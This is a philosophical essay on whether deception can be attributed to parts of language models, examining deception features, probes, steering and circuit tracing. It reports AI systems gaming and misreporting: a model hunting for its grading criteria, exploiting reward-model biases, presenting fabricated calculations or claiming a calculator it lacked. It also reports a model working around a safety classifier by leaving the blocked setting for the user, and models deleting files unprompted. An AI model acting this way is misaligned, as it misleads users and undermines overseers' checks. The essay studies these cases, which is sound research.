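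We can turn Pöyhönen's distinction into a deletion test. In a sentence meant to explain something, we replace the mental word only with what we already know about the part from the rest of the explanation, such as what activates it and what it affects. If we can still answer the same questions and make the same predictions about interventions, the word contributed nothing. Otherwise, we can see what it contributed from what is missing.

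This limit on replacement matters because if we could use any paraphrase, every word would be inert. Even "valve" would drop out of an explanation of how the heart pumps blood, because we could describe flaps of tissue that let blood through in only one direction. We also need to know which sense of the word is meant. Pöyhönen notes that "guessing" can mean making a well-informed estimate or picking lottery numbers in complete ignorance.

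Consider a famous experiment on a man whose surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of his brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Someone might explain this as follows:

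> The left hemisphere made up a reason for choosing the shovel because it did not know about the snow.

We can replace "did not know about the snow" with the statement that no signals from the snowy picture reached the left hemisphere, because surgeons had cut the fibres that would have carried them. The replacement loses nothing, since both versions predict that he would have answered differently if the left hemisphere had also received the picture. Here the test supports Bennett and Hacker, who say that ascribing knowledge to a hemisphere adds nothing in such cases.

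"Made up a reason" is different, because if we replace it with a description of how the hemisphere moved his mouth and tongue, we lose the puzzling fact that he gave a false account of his own choice. We also cannot tell from that description that he would have done the same thing by writing his answer down. The phrase therefore helps to identify what we are explaining, but we don't have to apply it to the hemisphere. We can apply it to the man, and Bennett and Hacker could accept the claim that he made up a reason because the parts of his brain that control speech received no signals about the snow.

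The test works in the same way for a language model. One might have said of Claude Opus 4.6's misreported number:

> The model reported 491 because it trusted its own calculation more than the tool.

We can replace "trusted" with the claim that the route from the earlier calculation influenced the output more than the route from the tool's result did, and lose nothing that Anthropic's attribution graph supports. We have to keep "reported", because without it we would be describing only the appearance of a number, and there would be no false statement about a tool to explain.

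The word "trusted" would add to the explanation if researchers found that the influence of each route depended on how reliable its source had been earlier in the conversation. We could then predict that a tool with a better record would have more influence, which we could not predict just from seeing that one route was stronger on one occasion. "Trust" would describe a task the model performs, weighing sources by their reliability, but researchers would still have to find out which parts perform it.

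### A dispute about detecting deception

In 2025, a similar disagreement arose among people interested in using interpretability to detect deception. Two researchers argued that even if we knew a network's algorithms in great detail, we would still need to know how those algorithms relate to states such as deceiving someone. Sometimes the relation is simple. For example, language models can have a "refusal direction" in their activations that reliably makes them decline a request. But the researchers thought that deception might not be like this. Citing Ryle's example of the university, they suggested that looking for an algorithmic counterpart to deception might even be a category mistake.

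A commenter objected that this was much too strong. They said that refusal already seems to have a useful internal counterpart, and that some algorithm must produce even a complicated capacity, such as recognising a good chess move. In the worst case, that algorithm is the entire network. Even then, it would be progress to find that deception depended on one half of the network rather than the other.

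One of the researchers replied that they had meant the worst case, and that if only the whole network implements a state, it is a mistake to look for a part or circuit that does. The other said the mistake is to expect a simple description. She added that even if every state that matters for safety had a simple counterpart, researchers might not find them all before models could carry out a deceptive plan. Both accepted that some states may have simple counterparts, and the commenter agreed that we cannot assume all of them do.

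I think the commenter was right about the phrase "category mistake". Ryle's visitor would be wrong however the university was organised, but we can find out by experiment whether deception depends on one direction, several circuits or the whole network. The researchers ended up defending a warning about what those experiments might find. That warning is reasonable, and it is more useful than the charge of nonsense because it helps us decide what to test.

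### What is the whole?

If mental words apply only to wholes, we need to know what the whole is, and this is disputed even for humans. John Searle argued against Bennett and Hacker that a brain is part of a person's body but not part of the person, and *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) raises a similar doubt. Bennett and Hacker answer that the brain is certainly part of the human being.

Bennett and Hacker would probably say that even a whole language model is not the kind of thing mental words apply to. They think it is a mistake to say that computers literally remember or calculate, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts that computers lack. This is a different mistake from applying mental words to parts. In 2006, they compared computers to filing cabinets and slide rules. A modern language model can answer questions and make assertions, and if it has access to a computer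 it can search for a missing file. These are some of the things that justified saying that the girl had a belief about the cat. They make the comparison with a slide rule much less convincing, though they do not prove that the model believes anything.

Suppose that something about a language model can believe and deceive. One candidate is the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France, so perhaps weights can have beliefs even when nobody is running them. But deceiving is an act done to a particular victim at a particular time, and weights stored on a disk don't act. The same weights can also generate text in thousands of conversations at once, including a claim in one and its denial in another. If the weights are the whole that mental words apply to, we should probably say that they have a disposition to deceive, and a circuit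 could be part of what underlies that disposition. To show this, researchers would have to study the circuit across many conversations.

The whole could instead be **one conversation**, meaning the network's activity while it processes and produces a particular text. This fits deceiving better, because a conversation has a user who ends up with a false belief. Bennett and Hacker's objection then applies almost unchanged, with the deceiving attributed to the running system rather than to a direction that is active for a few words. But on this view the deceiver exists only as long as the conversation does. If a model left itself notes and carried on a plan the next day, we would have to say either that a new deceiver had taken over or that the whole was larger than one conversation.

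Finally, the whole could be **the character** that the model plays. Companies train models to write as a helpful assistant, but users can ask for other characters. If a user asks for a scene from *Othello*, Iago deceives Othello and nobody deceives the user. A direction in the network is part of what produces Iago, but it is no more a part of him than an actor's brain cells are. So it would be a mistake to say that the direction deceived Othello, but not the mistake of treating a part as the whole.

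The assistant is a harder case than Iago, because a real person may believe the misleading things it says. If the assistant is the deceiver, then "misleads" describes that character, and we have to explain why the network produced a character that misleads people. The network's parts could then explain the deception as an actor's brain explains a performance, without any of them having the character's beliefs or intentions.

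## Does a deception feature explain deception?

If the deceiver is a running model or the character it plays, no feature inside the network is the deceiver. Researchers still name features after deception and sometimes cite them to explain why a model misled someone. Whether citing such a feature helps explain the behavior depends on what the feature's name is based on.

### How a feature gets its name

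The best-known early examples come from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. That was too many to read through, so they searched for relevant features by giving the model a prompt about a topic of interest and noting which features were most active. They often discarded features that were also active on prompts about other topics. Automatically generated labels helped them quickly see what each feature probably stood for.

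Templeton and colleagues compare such a label to a variable name in a computer program. The comparison is apt because a variable's name doesn't affect how the program runs, even if a programmer calls the variable "deception" and stores the date in it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* sets two conditions for trusting an interpretation of a feature. The concept must be reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and changing the feature must change the model's behaviour to match. For four simple features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, another model graded about a thousand activations each, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For the features related to deception, the paper shows some of the twenty texts that activate each feature most, and in some cases a steering experiment.

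The texts that activate a feature can fit its name loosely. The name "treacherous turns" suggests an AI turning on its makers, but the feature is active on a passage about a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete, and on one about websites that fill up with adverts once they dominate the market. The "secrecy or discreetness" feature is active on mentions of black ops, but also on the suggestion that someone could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym.

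A feature can also get its name from an instruction. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares a model's activations under instructions to be truthful and under instructions to deceive, and identifies the sparse features that differ most. Some of them are active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction, and the paper calls them "deception-associated features". But they might only indicate that someone has told the model to say something false, and the person who gives that instruction isn't deceived by the answer.

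### Three claims behind the name

The term "deception feature" may mean a feature that represents deception, one whose increased activity makes the model deceive people more often, or one that itself deceives.

Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about whole models, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

Dretske's requirement excludes only a feature that itself deceives. A feature that represents deception meets the requirement. A feature that makes the model deceive can also meet it, because something can cause deception without itself deceiving, as when a bribe makes an official lie. But to explain the deception, we would also have to know what activates the feature and how the rest of the network uses it.

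### What it adds to know that a feature represents deception

A language model needs to represent deception to predict crime novels well. We should therefore expect to find deception features even in honest models, and finding one is very little evidence about whether a model deceives its users. Templeton and colleagues similarly think that the existence of such features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, but that it is a reason to study when the features are active.

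For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features to search the model's training transcripts on a large scale. Its researchers regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a chosen feature's activity was in the top one percent relative to a comparison set. An automated pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. The researchers needed this step because a deception feature can be active when the model is not deceiving anyone.

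In one of the filtered transcripts, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. The label was useful because it brought the transcript to someone's attention. It adds less to the explanation, since the search commands already show what the model was looking for, and it is not clear whom the model would be manipulating by searching for files.

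The label contributes more in another case from the same card. A safety classifier, a separate program that checks the model's actions, stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the classifier was right. It then planned to omit the setting but leave a place for it, with a comment telling the user to add it when launching the script. As the model wrote this comment, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of these.

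If we delete the labels from this account, we lose evidence that the model was representing its plan as a way around a check. But the evidence does not show that the model thought it was doing something wrong. Anthropic also used a tool that turns activations into plain-language descriptions. In these descriptions, the task was legitimate and leaving the setting to the user was "the right call". Anthropic acknowledges that the tool can make up details, but still concludes that the secrecy and policy-violation features track the fact that the model is circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong.

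The label "secrecy feature active" supports only part of the interpretation that the model was hiding something it knew it shouldn't do. It also doesn't show whether the features influenced the plan or merely accompanied it. Researchers have to change the features to find out.

### A lever without a mechanism

Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value while the model wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad. The model then planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. This is evidence that the feature can make the model plan to deceive, but the value was far outside the feature's normal range.

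Another, more mundane explanation of the result is that increasing a feature for a topic tends to make the model write about that topic. If we force a model to write about secrecy while it is playing an assistant with private notes, it may well write about an assistant with a secret. Other features work similarly. When a feature that is active on insecure code was set to five times its maximum, the model wrote insecure code, including a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text. A network trained to continue text presumably must be able to produce whatever it recognises, so the same feature may be involved in both.

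A second experiment used a milder intervention. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, the model claimed to comply, although it cannot forget something that is still in the conversation. Just before its reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers held this feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Holding a feature for openness and honesty at a high value also produced an accurate answer.

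The conflict feature produced the same improvement as the second intervention, so we can't conclude that the second intervention worked by making the model honest. Perhaps the model treats the request as a dilemma and resolves it by telling the truth. Or perhaps its usual reply is a stock phrase that several different disturbances can prevent. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear whether the original reply was a deception on the richer definition, since the model may simply say what people say when someone asks them to forget something.

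The labels helped the researchers decide which features to try. It is also useful to know that changing a feature changes the model's behavior, even without knowing how. But Templeton and colleagues say that a truly satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits in which these features take part.

### Is the model lying when it says it isn't conscious?

The label matters much more in a later experiment. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked models to focus on their own focusing, without mentioning consciousness. Most models that denied having experiences under other prompts reported them under this one. To test whether these reports were role play, the researchers steered one model, Llama 3.3 70B, using features with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection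 methods" and "acts of deception and dishonesty". They then asked the model whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly.

In each trial, Berg and colleagues picked two to four of these features at random and either suppressed or amplified them together. The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of the 50 trials with suppression and in 16 percent of the 50 with amplification. If these reports were role play, one might have expected amplification to produce more of them. Berg and colleagues suggest that, taken at face value, the result means models may be role-playing when they *deny* having experiences, though they do not claim that the models are conscious.

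Described without the labels, the result is that changing certain directions changes how often the model says yes to a question. To conclude that the model's denials are dishonest, we would also need to know that the features control whether the model says what it believes. Labels based on what activates a feature cannot establish this.

The researchers therefore tried the same interventions on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people and models often answer with common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it scored higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. This is good evidence that the features affect more than what the model says about consciousness, but weaker evidence that they affect honesty, since a model can repeat a misconception because it has the facts wrong. Because the comparison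 is between suppression and amplification, the difference could also arise because amplification damages the model's answers.

In the control conditions, the researchers replaced the prompt about focusing with one about Roman history, one about consciousness as a concept, or no prompt at all. The model then reported no experience, whether they suppressed or amplified the features. If the features normally make the model lie about being conscious, we might expect suppressing them to produce reports of experience here too. One could reply that the model has experiences only while it attends to itself, so its other denials are honest. That fits the data, but it assumes a good deal about consciousness just so that we can keep calling these deception features. Berg and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model imitates human descriptions of experience without representing this as role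 play. Suppressing role-play features would not stop such imitation.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, that included a feature with the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The researchers first gave 38 models a made-up transcript of a party game in which players belong to secret teams. Each model played the hidden leader, called the Slugmaster, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then adjusted more than a hundred features with labels related to deception in Llama, but it still claimed to be a Snail. Steering could change the model's output in other cases, since suppressing a banana feature stopped it from mentioning bananas.

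In Google's Gemma, four features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models. The game also asks for lying, so the model may have treated it as a legal move. But if "tactical deception and misdirection methods" named the part of Llama that produces deception, suppressing it should still have affected these lies. The simplest way to reconcile the experiments is that the feature represents something related to deception and influences some answers but not others, and that we could not have told which ones from the label.

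Anthropic found an even clearer mismatch in Claude Mythos Preview, where amplifying features related to breaking rules sometimes made the model more likely to break them and sometimes less likely. Anthropic explains the decrease by saying that amplifying such a feature makes the transgression more salient, which leads the model to become cautious or refuse. These opposite effects are easy to understand if the feature represents rule-breaking and other parts of the network respond to it in different ways, but they are hard to explain if the feature itself does the rule-breaking.

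The same card also describes a case in which steering results begin to reveal a mechanism. Anthropic took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, and let it continue from just before that point. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. These effects were surprising and could not have been predicted from the labels alone. The researchers also measured how often the model stopped to think before acting, and found that positive emotions reduced this deliberation while negative ones increased it. Thinking less about risks is therefore a possible intermediate step between the steering and the destructive action. An equivalent finding for the deception features would identify what changes between a feature becoming active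 and the user reading something false.

### Does a feature understand deception?

A researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team has raised a more general objection to using a list of a model's features to explain what it understands. Suppose a model understands the concept of deception by activating a deception feature. We can then ask how the feature understands deception. If it has a smaller part that understands deception, the same question applies to that part, and so on without end. If it doesn't need such a part, it is unclear why the model needed the feature in order to understand.

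His example is a feature for Arabic. Someone who is told that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" learns that the network stores this information in one place and in a certain form. But most of the explanation is still missing. The feature might only detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might be sensitive to Arabic grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

This is close to Dretske's rule about cakes, except that the capacity is understanding a concept rather than deceiving. The regress starts only if the feature has to understand what it represents, and we can deny that it does. A fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank and helps explain why a driver stops at a petrol station, but it understands nothing about petrol. A feature might represent deception in the same way.

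This reply keeps the feature as part of an explanation, but most of the explanation has to come from what the rest of the network does with it. If the model understands deception, it does so because of how the network uses the feature. For example, the network might use the feature to predict that a deceived character will look for the money in the wrong drawer. The DeepMind researcher would probably agree, since he thinks a feature's meaning depends on its use in the network and can vary from one place to another. A feature that seems to stand for one thing, judging by the texts that activate it most, may have a broader function in a particular circuit.

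The reply doesn't help anyone who thinks the feature itself deceives, because it would need much more than a fuel gauge has to do that.

### What would count as an example of deception?

We could avoid relying on the texts that activate a feature most if we had a collection of cases in which a model was certainly deceiving someone, and another in which it certainly wasn't. We could then look for what distinguishes them inside the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with linear probes for strategic deception. A linear probe computes a score

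> s = w · h + b

from the activations h, and reports deception if s is high enough. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the scores match the labels on the examples. Since w is a direction in the network's activations, the probe also gives us something that we could call a deception direction. This name depends entirely on whether the examples that people labelled as deceptive really are.

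Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to evaluate such a detector. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may do so because whining has worked before, without any idea of what its owner will think. A poker player who bluffs acts on what she expects her opponent to believe.

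It is often hard to tell which of these a language model resembles. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. They think the habit is more likely, but one would have to investigate to find out.

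Another difficulty is role play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a scenario in which a model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip company policy forbids it to use. If the bot makes the trade anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. But the model may take the whole scenario as a request to play a dishonest trader, in which case there is no boss and it is not trying to deceive the real user. A probe trained on such cases might detect deception or just that the model is writing a dishonest character's lines, and calling it a deception probe does not settle which.

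Smith and colleagues give some evidence that models detect the fiction. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, an honesty test, in which it plays a secret service agent and the President asks it about a security breach. The model answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. They also asked several models whether MASK prompts looked like ones from real use, and most of the models rated most of the prompts much less plausible than real ones.

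The role-play objection has less force when a real user cannot see the instructions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompt instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. A system prompt usually comes from the company that deploys the model, and the person reading the answer may never see it. That person could end up with a false belief, even if the model is only doing what it was told.

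Prompts can also change what a model believes, if it believes anything. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They think the prompt may really have changed what it believes it is. In that case, "I am Qwen" is a mistake and not a lie, and labelling it as deceptive would train the probe on a mislabelled example.

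In another test, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help him build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. A model that was trying to deceive him would probably not have told him this, although Smith and colleagues mention that it might have tried to deceive him and failed.

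There are ways around some of these problems, but they have costs:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motives. They would still have to find out what it believes, and they would miss deception by true statements unless they asked the right follow-up questions.
- They could label a case as deceptive when the model writes out a plan to deceive. A detector trained on these labels might then work only for models that announce their plans.
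- They could train a model to lie. But a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have acquired a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.

A detector trained on simple cases may still work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they point out that we couldn't currently check. Recent results give some reason for caution. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from lies that a model was instructed to tell, but did much worse on lies that the model told without instructions. Using named features does not obviously help either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that detectors for Gemma 2 27B were not clearly better when they used sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations.

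In the easiest case that Smith and colleagues can imagine, a model has a feature that must be active whenever it deceives or lies. They add that this feature could be either a cause or a by-product of the deception. The difference matters little for detecting deception, but a by-product would not explain it. Similarly, interrogators can sometimes catch a liar because lying makes people nervous, but his sweating palms do not explain how he came up with his alibi.

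## Can deception be explained by parts with simpler mental states?

Even if no single feature deceives anyone, several parts could together produce deception by each doing something less clever. Dennett and two other philosophers, William Lycan and Robert Cummins, recommended explaining minds in general this way. We split a clever capacity into less clever ones, assign these to parts, and keep splitting until we reach parts whose work takes no cleverness.

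Philosophers call such parts homunculi, Latin for "little men". According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the word first referred to the tiny, fully formed humans that some thinkers believed every embryo contained. Homunculi in the mind sound just as silly if, say, a little man in the head ties our shoes by following a rulebook. Lycan replies that homunculi are useful as long as they do not "simply parrot the intelligent capacities being explained". He wants a team of homunculi, each more specialised and less talented than the person it belongs to.

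In his theory of repression, Freud explained how people hide painful wishes from themselves by proposing a censor, a homunculus that keeps such wishes out of consciousness. Sartre objected that the censor would have to recognise a wish in order to repress it, and would then have to hide what it had recognised. The censor would therefore be a deceiver too, and the theory would leave self-deception unexplained.

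Cummins called his version of the strategy functional analysis and compared it to an assembly line. A factory can build cars although no single worker can, because each worker does one small job and the line puts the jobs in order. In his view, an analysis explains more if the parts are much less sophisticated than the whole, if they differ from it in kind, and if much of what the whole can do comes from how they are organised. Cummins therefore treats the value of an analysis as a matter of degree, whereas Dretske's requirement rules some parts out.

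### When the splitting can stop

A word processor notices spelling mistakes by using one part to look up each word in a list. That part relies on a smaller one that compares the word with the entries, letter by letter. A circuit compares two letters by producing a high voltage if two patterns of voltages match and a low one if they don't. "Notices" and "looks up" sound mental, and perhaps "compares" does too, but the circuit can be described without any mental word. Dennett calls explaining an ability through simpler and simpler parts in this way *discharging* the homunculi. The word processor still notices mistakes, in whatever sense it did before, but the explanation no longer relies on a part that notices anything.

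We can state the condition that stops the regress by giving each capacity a whole-number rank r, where r is 0 if exercising the capacity requires no mental state.

> If a part with capacity A helps to explain a mental capacity B, then r(A) < r(B).

A capacity of rank 5 then needs at most five rounds of splitting. This limit depends on the ranks being whole numbers. If each part could be half as clever as the one above it, with ranks of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the parts would keep getting simpler forever and we would never reach one with no cleverness.

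This condition is stricter than checking at each step that no part has the capacity it explains. Someone might explain how we understand a sentence by positing a part that translates it into an inner language, and then explain how that part translates by positing a smaller part that understands both languages. Each step explains one capacity by a different one, but together the steps are circular. The ranks rule this out, because understanding would have to rank below itself.

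There is no established ranking of these capacities, but as a rough test, one is simpler than another if a system could have the first without the second, but not the second without the first. On the richer definition of deception, believing is simpler than deceiving, because a system could have beliefs without ever deceiving anyone, but could not deceive without having beliefs.

In a 2017 book, Dennett revised his picture of the lowest levels, describing neurons less as obedient clerks and more as living cells that compete for what they need. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suspect that this revision matters more than he realised. It need not prevent discharge, though, since even a cell with needs is made of molecules without needs.

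### Five ingredients of strategic deception

The two researchers who suggested that looking for deception inside a network might be a category mistake also listed five capacities that strategic deception probably requires. They hoped each would be easier to find than deception itself, though they expect some to need splitting further.

| Component | Could an honest system have it? | Mental capacity still to be discharged |
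|---|---|---|
| A model of the world | Yes | Taking things to be a certain way, perhaps wrongly |
| A model of itself | Yes | Representing what it is, what it knows and whether it is being tested |
| A model of the user | Yes | Representing what someone else believes |
| Long-term goals | Yes | Wanting something and pursuing it over time |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes, if the reasoning merely goes unwritten | Drawing conclusions from what it represents |

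Someone can have all five capacities without being a deceiver. A good teacher knows her subject and the limits of her own knowledge, works out what her pupils wrongly believe, pursues their education for years, and keeps many of her thoughts to herself. She lacks the arrangement of these capacities found in a deceiver, where the goal selects a statement *because* the model of the other person predicts that he will come to believe something false.

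We can test for this arrangement, because a deceiver would act differently if it expected its victim to react differently. The two researchers give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green in all circumstances. It is not a strategic deceiver, because what it says doesn't depend on anything it represents about its listeners.

An explanation of deception that appeals to hidden reasoning could easily break the rule about simpler parts. Reasoning can be hidden simply because the model doesn't write it down. It can also be hidden because the model is keeping it from an overseer, which is already concealment and may well be deception. An explanation that used "hidden reasoning" in the second sense would have the same problem as Freud's censor.

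### How far has anyone discharged them?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of these circuits let us replace a mental description of the model's behavior with a simpler one.

In one of them, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote the word "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". We might say that the model knows its state capitals, but we can explain its answer without attributing knowledge of any capital to any of these features.

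In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe connecting facts in this way as a kind of understanding. They consider it radically different from ours, partly because a model often uses several mechanisms for the same task at once. In the Dallas example, features for Dallas also promote "Austin" directly.

Another circuit explains a small part of the self-model in simpler terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to know which questions it can answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore answer wrongly when it recognises a name but knows little else. In one case it recognised a researcher's name and credited him with a paper that other people had written. Recognising a name is much simpler than knowing the limits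 of one's knowledge, but a deceiver would need far more than name recognition to tell whether anyone was testing it.

The best evidence for goals comes from a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent.

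"The model wants to please the reward model" is therefore a fair summary of why it adds the verse, and the circuit begins to show what this wanting consists of. The summary explains less well why the model answered "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The bias features had some influence on that answer, but routes that connect recipes to chocolate without them contributed most, so the answer was mostly an acquired habit.

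Of the five parts, the model of the user is probably the hardest to explain in terms of simpler parts, and deception depends on it more than on the other four. It has to represent what the user believes, including beliefs that the system itself represents as false. Language models can infer a writer's age, gender and education from a text, but a system could do that without representing anyone's beliefs.

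### How Claude got 0.8

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a circuit that produces a misleading answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, though the model cannot work out that cosine directly. As a hint, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news article about the research, the user also asked the model to double-check this answer.

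The model gave the cosine as 0.8. It is actually about 0.755, if we read 23423 as radians, and five times that is about 3.8. The attribution graph suggests that the model reached 0.8 in these steps:

1. The user's suggested answer activates features for "4".
2. The coming multiplication activates features for "5", and these activate features for dividing by 5.
3. The features for "4" and for dividing by 5 together activate a group that the researchers labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8".
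4. This group activates "say 8" features, which make "8" more likely as the next digit.

In effect, the model solved 5x = 4 and presented x as the cosine of 23423.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing each group of features in the real model. Suppressing any group reduced the activity of the later ones. Without the "4 / 5 → 0.8" group or the "say 8" features, the model was less likely to give a number beginning with 8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 also moved the answer away from 0.8.

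The researchers then changed the hint, and the model wrote a calculation that reached whatever answer the user suggested. By the same method, a hint of 3 should produce a cosine of 0.6.

A comparison with an easier problem makes the result more convincing. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it also wrote 0.8, so a reader who saw only the text would have had little reason to trust one answer more than the other. On the easier problem, however, the graph showed the model working out the square root of 64. Changing the hint made it second-guess itself along the way, but it still reached the right answer.

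The researchers selected this example from their successes. They analysed the model through a more interpretable substitute with 30 million features, and such graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had a clear guess beforehand about what they would find in this case.

If their account is right, no part of the circuit is dishonest. The features for "4" register what the user wrote, and the division is correct. The label "Say 8" means only that these features make the digit 8 more likely. The same parts could help answer a child's question, "What number times five makes four?" The answer misleads because the preceding text presents it as a cosine. The explanation therefore meets Dretske's requirement, and it leaves no mental capacity unexplained except that some features represent numbers.

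### Was anyone deceived?

A user who asked the model to check his answer and got the same answer back with supporting steps would reasonably conclude that the model had done the calculation independently. The model consistently responded this way as the hint changed, so it deceives under the weaker definition, which requires only that users predictably misread its answers.

The richer definition also requires that the model considered its answer false or unchecked, and that it gave the answer *in order to* make the user believe otherwise. The graph contains no sign of either. Of the five ingredients, it shows hidden reasoning in the harmless sense and something like a goal, to arrive at 4, but no model of the user's beliefs.

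The graph also omits the part of the computation where a motive would appear. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model attended to the hint, because their method does not trace what causes a model to attend to one piece of text rather than another. They conjecture that features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved. If the model only tends to agree with people, or to use any number it is given, it misled the user without trying to. But if it used the hint because it expected the user to mistake the result for a real check, it deceived the user. To distinguish these cases, one could tell the model that the user will test every step with a calculator. A deceptive model should then change its approach, while a model acting from habit might not.

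Lindsey and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning". The phrase is useful because it conveys that the conclusion came before the steps, and the experiments with different hints support this. But it suggests a motive, and nobody has found one.

They use another term, "bullshitting", for what happened when the model had to find the same cosine without a hint. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no real calculation. This is closer to lying than the hinted answer was, because the model made a false statement about what it had just done. It would be a lie only if the model didn't believe the statement, and a model that represents itself poorly might have no view about whether it has a calculator. The headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic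 scientists expose how AI actually thinks* also includes the claim that AI "sometimes lies", which the experiment did not establish.

Similar reasoning occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes models giving the same answer, with a plausible argument each time, when asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for about 7 percent of the question pairs. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found evidence that models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. A model that does this can produce a misleading argument without planning to mislead, because it only has to continue the text towards an answer it already represents.

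Other experiments test whether models mention the hints they use. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether she mentions it. *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had used one. The remaining cases may not be concealment, since *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint is not enough to make reasoning unfaithful. A model does many computations in parallel, so any account of them in ordinary sentences must leave out a lot. The cosine example is worse than an omission, because the model also presented a step that, as far as anyone can tell, it never carried out.

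*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, which covers models up to 2026, found that every Claude model was more open about a hint it had followed when the hint was wrong than when it was right. We might expect the opposite if models left out hints in order to get away with using them. The result is weak evidence against concealment, partly because the researchers could read only a summary of the newest models' reasoning.

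### Searle's interpreter

Searle thinks that splitting a mind into simpler parts never gets rid of the homunculus. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's summary, he argues that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. A voltage is a 1 or a 0 only because someone treats it that way. Comparing letters and adding numbers are operations on symbols, so if an explanation ends with parts that do these things, someone still has to interpret the voltages, even at the lowest level. That person's mind needs explaining as much as the one we started with.

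Searle used an extreme example to show how easy it is to make such interpretations. He claimed that if a wall is big enough, some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of a word-processing program, and we could say that the wall is running the program.

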